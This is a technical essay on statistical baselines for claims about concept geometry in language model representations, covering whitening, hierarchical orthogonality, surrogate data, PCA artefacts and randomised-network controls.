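Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the inner product. In an earlier paper, Park, Choe and Veitch defined a causal inner product as one that makes two concepts, such as a word's language and its gender, orthogonal if a model can vary them independently. They use uᵀΣ⁻¹v, which is the ordinary dot product after whitening.

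Whitening has side effects that have nothing to do with concepts. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three properties that hold exactly when we estimate the covariance from the same N vectors that we whiten. Their mean is zero, their covariance is the identity matrix, and their average squared length is d. These properties nearly fix the typical angle as well. The squared dot products of all ordered pairs, counting each vector with itself, must add up to N²d. If all the vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is

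(N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

For Gemma's vocabulary, the square root of this is 0.022, the same as for random directions. Whitening therefore makes the angles in the vocabulary as a whole match those of random vectors, regardless of what the model has learned. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening greatly reduced the cosines between word vectors in all seven models it covered, from word2vec to GPT-2.

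But whitening fixes only the average. Gemma's vocabulary has about 33 billion pairs of tokens, and a category of 100 words accounts for only 4,950 of them, so those words could all be very similar to one another without visibly changing the average. Whitening would make all tokens exactly orthogonal only if the space had at least as many dimensions as tokens, and Gemma-2B has 125 tokens per dimension. A cosine near zero after whitening is therefore the default, while a large one still needs an explanation. Yet *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable.

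Whitening is still useful. When Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with centring alone, the predicted right angles disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors produced features with no coherent meaning. Neither result shows that the causal theory explains why whitening helps.

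In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested the theory more directly by using whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Their control was a fake covariance matrix with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, which rescaled the space by the same amounts in meaningless directions. Real whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference), so the particular directions in the covariance contributed nothing measurable in this task. The task is quite different from Park and colleagues' hierarchy test, so the result is only indirect evidence about that test.

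### Joy, sadness and nonsense

The main objection to the hierarchy result first appeared on the forum LessWrong, in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, developed it further. They applied Park and colleagues' method to two new word lists from ChatGPT. One list sorted words under emotions such as joy and sadness, and the other had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each.

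The plots for the nonsense categories looked much like those for animals, with simplices and the same right angles. Real categories also showed these patterns when random vectors replaced the trained unembeddings. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal too, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Golechha and colleagues attribute these results to the combination of high dimension and whitening, which they say makes almost everything almost orthogonal. They call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

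The objection is weakest for the emotions. Replying on LessWrong, Park pointed out that the plot used vectors for sadness and for all emotions, but no estimated vector for joy. When joy and sadness were both estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, which is ten standard deviations above the mean for random directions, so the two are not orthogonal. A positive value is not very surprising, since both are emotions and the words for them occur in similar sentences.

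The nonsense categories are harder to dismiss. If made-up concepts produce the same picture, the picture cannot be evidence for real ones.

### The controls came afterwards

Park and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 3 June 2024. In the LessWrong reply, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and said that a second version, uploaded in response to the objection, added them. That version is dated 9 October 2024, and the version published at ICLR in 2025 also includes the main controls. The objectors acknowledged on LessWrong that the new shuffling controls were much better, but at ICLR both groups stood by their conclusions.

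One control replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between the parent and the difference is then far from zero, and Park and colleagues take this as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain their result. They are right, but the reason is simple geometry. If a child c and a random parent q are unrelated and equally long, then c·q is about 0, and

cos(c − q, q) ≈ −‖q‖² / (√2 ‖q‖²) ≈ −0.71.

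Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to each other, so neither is orthogonal to their difference. The theory requires the parent's vector p to be orthogonal to the difference c − p, where c is the child's vector. This holds only if c·p equals p·p, which means that the component of c along p is p itself. Random vectors don't have this property by default, so near-orthogonality in high dimensions does not explain it.

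Another control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. A "mammal" group might then contain the vectors for dog, sandwich and running, and its "animal" parent would contain those three and the vectors for France, scientist and diamond. The cosines between the parent and difference vectors stayed near zero. So nonsense concepts satisfy the prediction as long as they are nested, much as the objectors had found.

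In the last control, Park and colleagues broke the nesting by drawing 70% of each group's words independently, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. With the real vectors the cosines remained near zero, but with shuffled vectors they fell to about −0.2. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

### Why nesting gives a right angle

We can work out both shuffled results with simple averages. Suppose the parent has n words, m of which belong to the child. Let the word vectors be independent random vectors with mean zero and average squared length s. Let p and c be the averages of the parent's and the child's word vectors.

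The parent vector p is the mean of n word vectors, so p·p is the sum of n² dot products, divided by n². The dot product of a word vector with itself is s on average, and the dot product of two different word vectors is 0 on average. The sum includes n products of a vector with itself, so p·p is s/n on average. The child vector c is the mean of m word vectors, so c·p is the sum of mn dot products, divided by mn. The child's m words all appear in the parent too, so m of these products pair a vector with itself, and c·p is also s/n on average. The expected value of (c − p)·p is therefore zero. Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation in an appendix.

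Now take an independent 70% sample from each group. The parent's average still overlaps fully with itself but contains fewer words, so p·p rises to s/(0.7n). A child word lands in both samples only 49% of the time. That leaves 0.49m products of a word with itself, out of 0.7m × 0.7n, and c·p is still s/n. So (c − p)·p is now negative. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives

cos ≈ −0.3 / √(n/m − 0.4).

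| Parent words | Child words | All words | Independent 70% samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 500 | 190 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 400 | 0 | −0.33 |

Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. It is about nine standard deviations from zero for random directions, but the sampling scheme alone produces it when a child has 38% of its parent's words. The formula that gives this figure applies to plain averages, whereas their vectors come from discriminant analysis. They describe the two kinds of vector as similar, so the match between the formula and their result is probably not a coincidence.

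The calculation also explains why real categories behave differently. Shuffled words have nothing in common, so p is only the noise left after averaging, and p·p comes entirely from each word vector's dot product with itself. The words of a real category share a component that averaging does not remove. This component dominates both p·p and c·p, so the missing overlap has little effect.

### Held-out words and made-up parents

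The 70% samples thus provide good evidence that the words in a WordNet group have similar unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues also tested this directly by estimating each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projecting the remaining 30% onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members had projections near 1, and random words had projections near 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out members also had projections of about 0.

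The word lists include plurals, which may be a weakness. If "dog" is in the training sample and "dogs" is in the test sample, the pair can leak information between the samples, like the near-copied texts in the previous section. Shuffling item by item cannot reveal this leak.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took more precautions against such nuisance properties in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained a classifier for each of 35 broad WordNet categories on two-thirds of the unembedding vectors in the Pythia models and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they tried to predict the categories from properties such as a token's frequency and length, tested random sets of tokens with matching properties, and shuffled labels only among similar tokens. The categories became decodable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, so the unembedding vectors probably encode word categories.

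However, words can be similar within each group without the groups forming a hierarchy. Suppose we invent a parent category by combining five unrelated groups of 100 words, such as fish, tools, diseases, fabrics and sports. The cosine between two words averages 0.1 if they are from the same group and 0 if they are from different groups. With plain averages over independent 70% samples, the expected cosine between this parent and the difference is −0.02. The invented parent passes the test because each group contributes equally to it.

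Groups of unequal size are more informative. If the made-up parent combines a group of 400 words with an unrelated group of 100, the expected cosines are about +0.4 for the larger group and −0.5 for the smaller one. WordNet's groups vary in size, so the consistently small cosines in Gemma are probably some evidence that related groups share a parent component. A direct test would keep the smallest groups intact and reassign them to parents at random, as the previous section's restricted test did with whole families of animals.

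Even a clear pass would not confirm the theory's explanation for the right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) builds artificial word vectors whose similarity depends only on how far apart two words are in the WordNet tree. The similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as does the rate at which words appear together in Wikipedia. With Park and colleagues' estimator and 70% samples, the cosines were again close to zero for true parents but not for shuffled parents. The artificial vectors contain the hierarchy because the tree sets their similarities, but nobody designed them to let a model change one concept without disturbing another, so the right angles need not exist for that purpose.

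### Similarity between siblings

The theory also predicts that siblings such as mammal and bird have similar vectors, because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues found this in Gemma, where concepts closer together in the WordNet tree had vectors with higher cosine similarity.

Similarity between a parent and child means little, because nesting alone produces it. In the plain-average model, a child with m of its parent's n words has an expected cosine with the parent of about √(m/n), even if the words are random. For 100 words out of 500, that is 0.45. Siblings mostly have different words, so their cosine in this model is near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.022. As expected, parents and children remained similar in the shuffled vectors, but the similarity between siblings vanished. The shuffle preserves any words siblings share, so shared words cannot explain the similarity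 between siblings in the real data.

Similarity between siblings is the paper's best evidence for a hierarchy. The made-up parent of fish, tools and diseases would fail this test because its children have nothing in common. But this similarity is less striking than orthogonality, because we would expect it in any system that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses.

The finding also concerns only the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they call the geometry of internal layers an open question. Nava and Wyart looked for the tree pattern in middle-layer activations of Gemma and Llama and found it above their shuffled baselines, but much weaker than in the unembeddings.

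### Changing the logits

Park and colleagues also describe an intervention that adds the normalised difference between two parent vectors, such as animal minus plant, to the final activation. This should make animal words more probable relative to plant words without changing the probability of mammal words relative to reptile words. The table gives the average change in the logit difference and its standard deviation over pairs of words.

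| Direction added | Change between the parents | Pair of children | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal, reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal, food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete, player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but nonsense categories would produce it too. Each logit is a dot product, so adding a vector changes the difference between two logits by the dot product of that vector with the difference between the corresponding unembedding vectors. This change is the same for every prompt, and we can calculate it without running the model. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this test from all the words in each group, including those they used to measure the effect.

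Two random groups of m words each, with whitened d-dimensional vectors and plain averages, provide a baseline. A word's dot product with its own group's average is about d/m, because the word is part of that average, and its dot product with the other group's average is about 0. After normalising, the expected change between the groups is √(2d/m), which is 6.4 for groups of 100 words and 14.3 for groups of 20. All the words in a parent group contribute equally to its average, so the expected change between two of its children is 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 over pairs of words. These numbers are close to the published ones, and the published comparison has no shuffled version. To be informative, the test would need to measure the effect on held-out words.

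### The corners of a simplex

The objection most damages the claim about polytopes. Any few vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex, so finding one for mammals, birds and fish is not evidence of anything about Gemma. Park replied that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a meaningful length, which leads naturally to polytopes. That is a reasonable description of the theory, but it abandons the claim that the simplex is an empirical discovery.

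The plots are impressive because the words cluster tightly at the corners, while the rest of the vocabulary sits near the origin. Random categories produce the same pattern if we plot the words we used to estimate the vectors. A word's dot product with the average of its own random category is about d/m, as is the squared length of that average. On a scale where the corner is at 1, the category's words are therefore centred on 1 and all other words on 0. The standard deviation is √(m/d), or 0.22 for a category of 100 words, which is small enough for a clear triangle. New words from the same random category would land near the origin.

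The size of the simplex is more informative than its shape. One LessWrong reader repeated the nonsense experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but the corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is expected because averaging unrelated vectors cancels most of their length. A typical whitened vector has length 45, and the average of 100 unrelated ones has length 4.5. If the words in a category had an average cosine of just 0.05 with one another, their average would have length 11. Comparing a corner's distance from the centre with its value under shuffling would therefore test whether the category's words belong together.

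## Surrogate data that keep the covariance and remove the concepts

The baselines for Gemma's word vectors relied on every direction being equally likely, which is roughly true after whitening. Activations inside a model usually vary far more in some directions than in others, so a fair test of their shape needs surrogate data, which are artificial activations that match chosen statistics of the real ones and are otherwise random. Choosing these statistics is difficult because matching too few makes the surrogates easy to tell from real activations, but matching too many reproduces the shape we want to test.

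### Why random directions are too weak

Activations are anisotropic, meaning they share a common direction and so all look similar. *Context Is King* gives an example from Gemma-31B, using prompts that put the weekdays into a made-up order. The centroids of days adjacent in the made-up order had an average cosine of 0.986 (about 10 degrees), and the centroids of days adjacent in the real week had an average of 0.979 (about 12 degrees). Random directions would be about 90 degrees apart, so almost any two activations would look closely related by comparison.

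The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average of all the centroids from each one. This removes the shared direction and makes the small differences between pairs visible. But centred vectors add up to zero, so if N of them have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(N−1), or −0.17 for the seven weekdays. A mildly negative cosine between two centred concepts is therefore expected and does not mean that the model represents them as opposites.

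Centring does not remove the few directions that dominate the remaining variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

measures how many dimensions the data effectively use. The cosine between two unrelated centred vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√D, in place of 1/√d for random directions in d dimensions. This approximation is too high when a single direction dominates, but the effect is still large. If one direction out of 4,096 holds half the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.34, compared with 0.016 for random directions.

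Seven random points in a high-dimensional space have an effective dimension of almost 6, the maximum for seven centred points. In *Context Is King*, the effective dimension of the weekdays in their natural order was 4.8 in Gemma-31B and 5.0 in Qwen-27B. Random points would rarely give values this low, but seven unrelated words might if a few directions dominate the activations in general.

### A ladder of surrogates

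Each row of the table keeps more of the real data than the one above it.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of matched length | Length of each vector | Shared direction, dominant dimensions, all similarity between concepts |
| Cone-preserving data | Length of each vector and its angle to the mean | Dominant dimensions around the mean, similarity between concepts |
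| Gaussian data with the real covariance | Mean, and variance in every direction | Clusters, curves, extreme values, similarity between particular concepts |
| Maximum-entropy data | Mean, and covariance along several axes of the dataset | Coordination between those axes |

We make a random vector of matched length by drawing d independent normal numbers and rescaling the result. This is a good control for effects of length alone. For instance, *Context Is King* replaced the activation for one day with that for another, and found that a random vector of the same length changed the answer only at the chance rate.

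For cone-preserving data, let u be the unit vector along the mean activation. We split each centroid c into a part along u and a remainder,

c = (c·u)u + r,

and replace r with a random vector of the same length at right angles to u. The surrogates then lie in the same narrow cone as the real centroids. But if the analysis starts by mean-centring, it removes most of what makes the cone special, and the result is nearly the same as with random directions. Cone-preserving surrogates are mainly useful for analyses that skip this step.

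### Matching the covariance

The covariance-matched version needs a background sample of activations from ordinary text, taken at the same layer and kind of token position as the concepts.

1. Compute the mean μ of the n background activations, subtract it from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Draw a list w of n independent standard normal numbers and compute x = μ + Xᵀw/√(n−1). This is one surrogate centroid.
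3. Repeat step 2 once per concept, then rescale the set around its mean to match the spread of the real centroids.
4. Run the whole analysis on the surrogates, including any centring and any search for the best plane or layer, and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and compute the p-value with the usual formula.

Step 2 works because a random mixture of the centred activations has the sample covariance, XᵀX/(n−1). We never need to compute the full d-by-d matrix. The surrogates always lie in the span of the background sample, so n should be much larger than the effective dimension.

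The choice of background sample affects what the test can detect. If we used the seven weekday centroids themselves, and they formed a flat ring, most of the variance would lie in two directions and the surrogates would fall close to the same plane. We could then test whether the points are evenly spaced around a circle, but not whether their flatness is surprising. The matched-covariance null for word categories, described earlier, was strict for the same reason. With a background sample that excludes weekdays, we can test both spacing and flatness.

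Gaussian surrogates also lack the extreme values of real data. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how directions in the weights of 21 language models affect the scores of output tokens. It compared directions for 12 concepts with 192 random Gaussian directions matched in dimension, length and treatment of covariance. In every model, the concept directions had a more uneven effect, changing the scores of a few tokens far more than the rest. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, was higher by 2.4 on average. This difference was the paper's finding, but it would be a problem in a test of concept geometry, because a few extreme values could lead us to reject the Gaussian null even if the concepts had no particular arrangement.

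### Maximum-entropy surrogates

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether patterns in the activity of many neurons are a by-product of simpler properties, such as each neuron's activity changing smoothly over time and many neurons behaving alike. One such pattern is rotation, in which the combined activity of neurons in an animal's motor cortex follows a path like part of a circle when the animal moves its arm. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which applies the method to people with paralysis, explains that low-dimensional rotations can appear by chance in a large enough dataset.

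The method treats the data as a three-dimensional table Z, indexed by time, neuron and experimental condition. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* writes out the steps. We first subtract the means along each axis. We then compute one covariance matrix per axis by summing over the other two. For two times i and j, for example, the entry is

Σᵀ(i, j) = Σₖ Σ꜀ Z(i, k, c) Z(j, k, c),

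where k runs over neurons and c over conditions. Finally, we draw surrogates from the distribution that has the highest possible entropy while matching the means and these covariances on average. High entropy means that the distribution adds as little further structure as possible, and for constraints of this kind it is Gaussian. The surrogates are as smooth in time as the real data, and their neurons are as correlated, but nothing coordinates the two in the way a rotation requires.

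Whether a test rejects the null hypothesis also depends on how much data there is. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared rotations in neurons with those in muscles and limb movements, using 1,000 surrogates. The rotations in neurons were significant with the full population, but not with a subset matched in size to the much smaller number of muscle and movement signals. So if a wide language model gives a significant result and a narrower one doesn't, that alone doesn't show that the wider model has more structure.

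For concept geometry, the three axes could be concepts, activation dimensions and prompts. But the covariance matrix across concepts, S, determines the distances between them, because the squared distance between concepts i and j is S(i, i) + S(j, j) − 2S(i, j). Surrogates that match S would reproduce the weekday ring on average, so the test could almost never reject the null hypothesis. A test for a ring should therefore match the covariances across dimensions and prompts but not across concepts. The study of the auditory cortex similarly chose which covariances to match, using three types of surrogate that match the covariance across time alone, across time and neurons, or across all three axes.

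### Arches and waves from smoothness

Suppose a study plots the centroids for the years 1900 to 1999 on their first two principal components and finds an arch, with the first and last years curving towards each other. The curve may have no special meaning, because principal component analysis (PCA) produces an arch from almost any sequence that changes smoothly. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Shinn (2023) showed that smooth data can also produce components that look like oscillations when nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, stresses that PCA optimises particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

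Suppose N items lie on a ring and the similarity of two items depends only on the number of steps between them. Each row of the similarity matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, cos(2πmj/N) and sin(2πmj/N) for item j and a whole number m. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Su-Chan Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for regular grids of particles, where the components match the waves that fit the grid. On the ring, if similarity declines gradually with distance, the slowest wave has the most variance, so the first two components are one cosine and one sine, and plotting them against each other gives a circle.

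For items on a line, the mth component is approximately cos(πmt), where t runs from 0 at the first item to 1 at the last. The first component, x = cos(πt), puts the items in order. The second is y = cos(2πt) = 2x² − 1, so plotting it against the first gives a parabola, which is the arch.

A random walk is enough to produce an arch. If each year's centroid is the previous year's plus an independent step in a random direction, the variance of component m is proportional to 1/m². The first component then explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, so the arch they form accounts for about three quarters of the total.

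Random directions and covariance-matched Gaussian points can't reveal this effect, because they draw each item independently and so lack smoothness. Shuffling the years removes it too. The surrogates have to keep the similarity between neighbours, as maximum-entropy surrogates do when they match the covariance across time. For the years, we could average the similarity of all pairs at each separation, build a covariance matrix from these averages, and draw every activation dimension independently from a Gaussian with that covariance. These surrogates will also form an arch, so the real arch is interesting only if it differs from theirs. Otherwise, it is evidence that nearby years have similar activations, but not that the model bends its timeline or encodes a second variable.

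### An order imposed by the prompt

*Context Is King* tests whether the ring of weekdays persists when a prompt redefines the calendar. Each prompt lists the days in a scrambled order, rules out the normal one, and asks which day comes a certain number of steps after a given day. Six wordings and step counts from one to six give 36 questions per day. A day's centroid is the average activation at the last token before the answer, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. After mean-centring, the distance between two days is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their centroids. In the RSA template, the distance is the number of steps between them around the ring.

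The table gives average scores over ten scrambled orders, using either the imposed or the natural order as the template.

| Model | Imposed order, days | Imposed order, months | Natural order, days | Natural order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
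| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

In the larger models, the representations clearly follow the imposed order, while in Qwen-9B they largely keep the natural order of the week. Without any imposed order, the natural ring scores about 0.6 to 0.8 for weekdays, months and clock hours. A direct comparison in Gemma-31B also supports this. Under a scrambled prompt, the weekday centroids scored 0.84 on the imposed order and −0.04 on the natural order. Under a natural prompt, they scored −0.10 on the imposed order and 0.87 on the natural order.

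An appendix uses what the paper calls a cone-preserving null to check that the cone of activations does not explain these scores. For each scramble, the null reassigns the day names among the real centroids 2,000 times. This keeps the cone, but it also keeps every distance between the centroids, so it is a label permutation and not surrogate data. Over all possible shuffles, each pair of names receives each distance equally often, so the average correlation is zero for any set of points, and a cone cannot raise it. The shuffle is still a good test of the order. The researchers drew the imposed orders at random, so exchangeability holds by design.

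All ten scrambles passed for all five sets of items in both large models. For the sets of twelve (months, zodiac signs and clock hours), no shuffle reached the real score, so p < 0.001. For the sets of seven (weekdays and musical notes), the p-values were at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Qwen-27B. These larger values do not mean that the geometry is weaker, since Gemma-31B scored higher on weekdays than on months. Seven items can form only 360 distinct rings, so a p-value of 0.008 means that about three rings, including the imposed one, reached the real score. At that p-value, roughly 15 of 2,000 shuffles matched the real score. *Context Is King* attributes these ties mainly to rotations and reflections of the imposed ring, but those would account for only five or six of them. The result is convincing because ten independently drawn orders all passed. If the activations were unrelated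 to the order, the probability of ten p-values at or below 0.008 would be about 10⁻²¹.

The questions could produce a ring for the sets of twelve. In the natural order, January's centroid averages activations that precede the answers February to July, and February's averages those that precede March to August, so neighbouring months share five of their six answers and opposite months share none. If the activation before an answer mostly encodes that answer, the averages will form a ring even if the model doesn't represent the months as a ring. The model would still have to know the imposed order to answer correctly, so this would not undermine the claim that the prompt sets the order. Weekdays avoid the problem because any two of the seven days share five of their six answers. They also scored 0.67 in Gemma-31B with one-step questions alone.

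Claims about shape require other evidence. *Context Is King* measures whether a ring is closed by dividing the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. For weekdays in Gemma-31B, this ratio was 2.09 when the prompt gave only the order of the days, and 1.09 when it also included the statement that the last day leads back to the first. The ratio was 2.19 when the prompt named those two days together without relating them. A seven-point random walk has a ratio of about 3 on centred cosine distances, so smoothness along a line does not explain a ratio near 1.

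Another test uses persistent homology, a method that gradually connects nearby points and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. With an imposed cycle of arbitrary words, the main loop in Gemma-31B lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points of the same number and dimension. Random points are the weakest kind of baseline. In thousands of dimensions they are almost equally far apart, so their loops fill in almost at once, and any uneven spacing in the data can give a large ratio. In Qwen-27B, even an imposed tree, which should have no loop, gave a ratio of 4.7. Covariance-matched points would be a fairer baseline.

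### Permuting dimensions within conditions

Zeng and Wang used a different null in their study of models that infer a hidden rule. In each trial, the model was given a nonsense word, responded left or right, and was then told whether it had earned $25, $5 or nothing. Correct trials fall into eight conditions, one for each combination of two hidden rules (called contexts), two responses and two rewards. Zeng and Wang tested whether the model encodes context the same way regardless of response and reward, using two measures that Bernardi and colleagues introduced in *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020).

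Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a boundary between the two contexts also separates them in conditions the classifier has not seen. Each context covers four conditions. We train a linear classifier on three conditions from each context, test it on the remaining two, and average the accuracy over all 16 ways of holding out one condition from each context. Ordinary decoding is easier because the test trials come from the same conditions as the training trials.

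The parallelism score measures how consistently switching context moves the activations in the same direction. We match each of the four conditions in one context with a different condition in the other, take the difference between the average activations in each match, and average the cosines between all six pairs of the resulting four vectors. We repeat this for all 24 ways to match the conditions, and the score is the highest average.

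Before each new word appeared, cross-condition generalisation for context was about 0.90 in sessions without inference and 0.93 in sessions with it. The parallelism score rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. Zeng and Wang built the null distribution by randomly reordering the activation dimensions separately for each of the eight conditions. This preserves the values within each condition but breaks any direction that the conditions share.

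Reordering the coordinates separately in each condition also destroys the direction common to all activations, except for the part that is equal in every coordinate. If the common vector has a few very large coordinates, reordering moves them to different places in each condition. Two condition vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, but after separate reordering they could be about 1.4 apart.

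Losing the common vector does not by itself make the null too easy to reject. The vector cancels out of every difference, so it does not affect the parallelism score of the real data. The classifier also works on standardised dimensions, which removes the mean. If we kept the common vector and scrambled only the rest, the average cosine for a given matching would still be about 0 and the average accuracy about 0.5.

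Losing the dominant dimensions matters more. If two vectors each have p coordinates that average zero and we randomly reorder the coordinates of one vector, their cosine has a variance of exactly 1/(p − 1), however unevenly the real variance was distributed across dimensions. The null therefore gives all dimensions equal weight, much like random directions of matched length. For a single matching, the average of six cosines has a standard deviation of about 1/√(6D) in D effective dimensions, which is 0.013 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.20 for 4. A score of 0.2 would therefore look extreme under the null but be ordinary for eight arbitrary points in a space with a few dominant directions. Applying PCA first, as Zeng and Wang optionally did, does not help, because the reordering mixes the large components with the small ones.

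The null is thus too easy to reject, although scores of 0.60 to 0.70 would probably still be unusual under a stricter one. We could draw the eight averages from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations, then add back the real variation between trials. Or we could compare context with the other ways of splitting the same eight conditions into two groups of four, which keeps every distance between conditions the same. Zeng and Wang computed their scores for all 35 splits, but a test with only 35 splits can't give a p-value below 1/35.

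Their main claim is about the difference between sessions with and without inference, which they tested by shuffling those two labels across sessions 10,000 times. A common direction or a few dominant dimensions would affect both groups, so this comparison is less vulnerable to them. However, the sessions came from 11 models, and larger models made the inference more often and encoded the context more clearly. Shuffling across models ignores this, just as shuffling labels across fish, birds and dogs ignores the animal families. Part of the difference may therefore reflect model size. A restricted test would shuffle the labels only within each model.

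Comparing the same models before and after training on the task avoids that problem because model size stays fixed. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, cross-condition generalisation for context from 0.591 to 0.666, and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638.

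## Untrained networks and word statistics as baselines

Researchers can use surrogate data, which match a few chosen statistics of a network's activations, or run the whole analysis on a different system that lacks whatever the claim is about. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture, tokeniser and input text shows whether training added the structure. A table of how often words occur together is a stricter baseline because it contains some of the simplest regularities that a language model learns.

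### Why random weights preserve similarities

A layer with random weights scrambles the coordinates of its inputs but barely changes the angles between them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with p rows and independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/p. On average, the dot product of two outputs then equals that of the two inputs. For inputs of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√p, or 0.016 for 4,096 rows.

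Networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If two inputs meet at an angle θ, a wide random layer followed by ReLU gives outputs with a cosine of about

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Cosines of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.32, 0.61 and 0.91 after one such layer, and 0.49, 0.68 and 0.92 after two. All the vectors become more similar, so some anisotropy appears without training, but the order of the similarities doesn't change. RSA with cosine distances and a rank correlation depends only on this order, so it would give such a network almost the same score as the raw input. This calculation leaves out the attention in transformers. Transformers also have residual connections, which preserve the input even better by adding each layer's input to its output.

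In a fully untrained model, word vectors are random, so "Monday" is no closer to "Tuesday" than to "salmon". But texts can still have similar representations because they share words. If two 20-word sentences have eight words in common, the averages of their word vectors have a cosine of about 0.4. Positive film reviews share words such as "wonderful", which is probably enough for a probe to detect sentiment in an untrained network.

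The same effect can shape concept centroids. Suppose a researcher collects natural sentences about each weekday and averages the activations at the day's name. In an untrained transformer, attention mixes in the random vectors of the preceding words, so each centroid partly reflects how often different words come before that day. If "Friday" and "Saturday" often follow the same words, their centroids will be closer together, and the untrained network may show part of a ring. If the researcher instead uses one template and changes only the day, the untrained network gives seven roughly equidistant points. This is a much easier baseline to beat than the one from natural text, because almost any real ring will exceed it.

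### Testing against randomised networks

A network can be randomised in several ways. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared four randomised versions of the Pythia language models with the trained originals.

| Version | What remains from training |
|---|---|
| Original weights from before training | Nothing |
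| All weights redrawn at random | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| All weights redrawn except the word vectors | The same, plus the trained word vectors |
| Trained weights, but a new random vector every time a word occurs | All the other weights, but no consistent identity for any word |

Redrawing the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights controls for their size, which training changes and which could affect a score by itself. Keeping the trained word vectors and redrawing only the other weights shows what the layers add to the word vectors, which may already contain much of the geometry.

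Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test. They apply the same method to the trained network and to 20 randomised copies, training a new probe on each copy, and compute a p-value from the scores with the usual formula. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it scores better than every copy. A Bonferroni correction for even two layers would make a significant result impossible. Researchers who want to search over layers need either many more copies or the max-statistic correction.

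Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three probing tasks. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations. Every layer of the trained network did better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the randomised networks, though the gap grew in later layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the baseline is high when individual words carry much of a review's sentiment, and the test with 20 copies has little power.

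The second task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only the middle layers passed. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The randomised copies kept their trained word vectors. These vectors alone predicted location better than chance, but the final layers of the trained model did better than the randomised layers. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper describes a change in R² from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.

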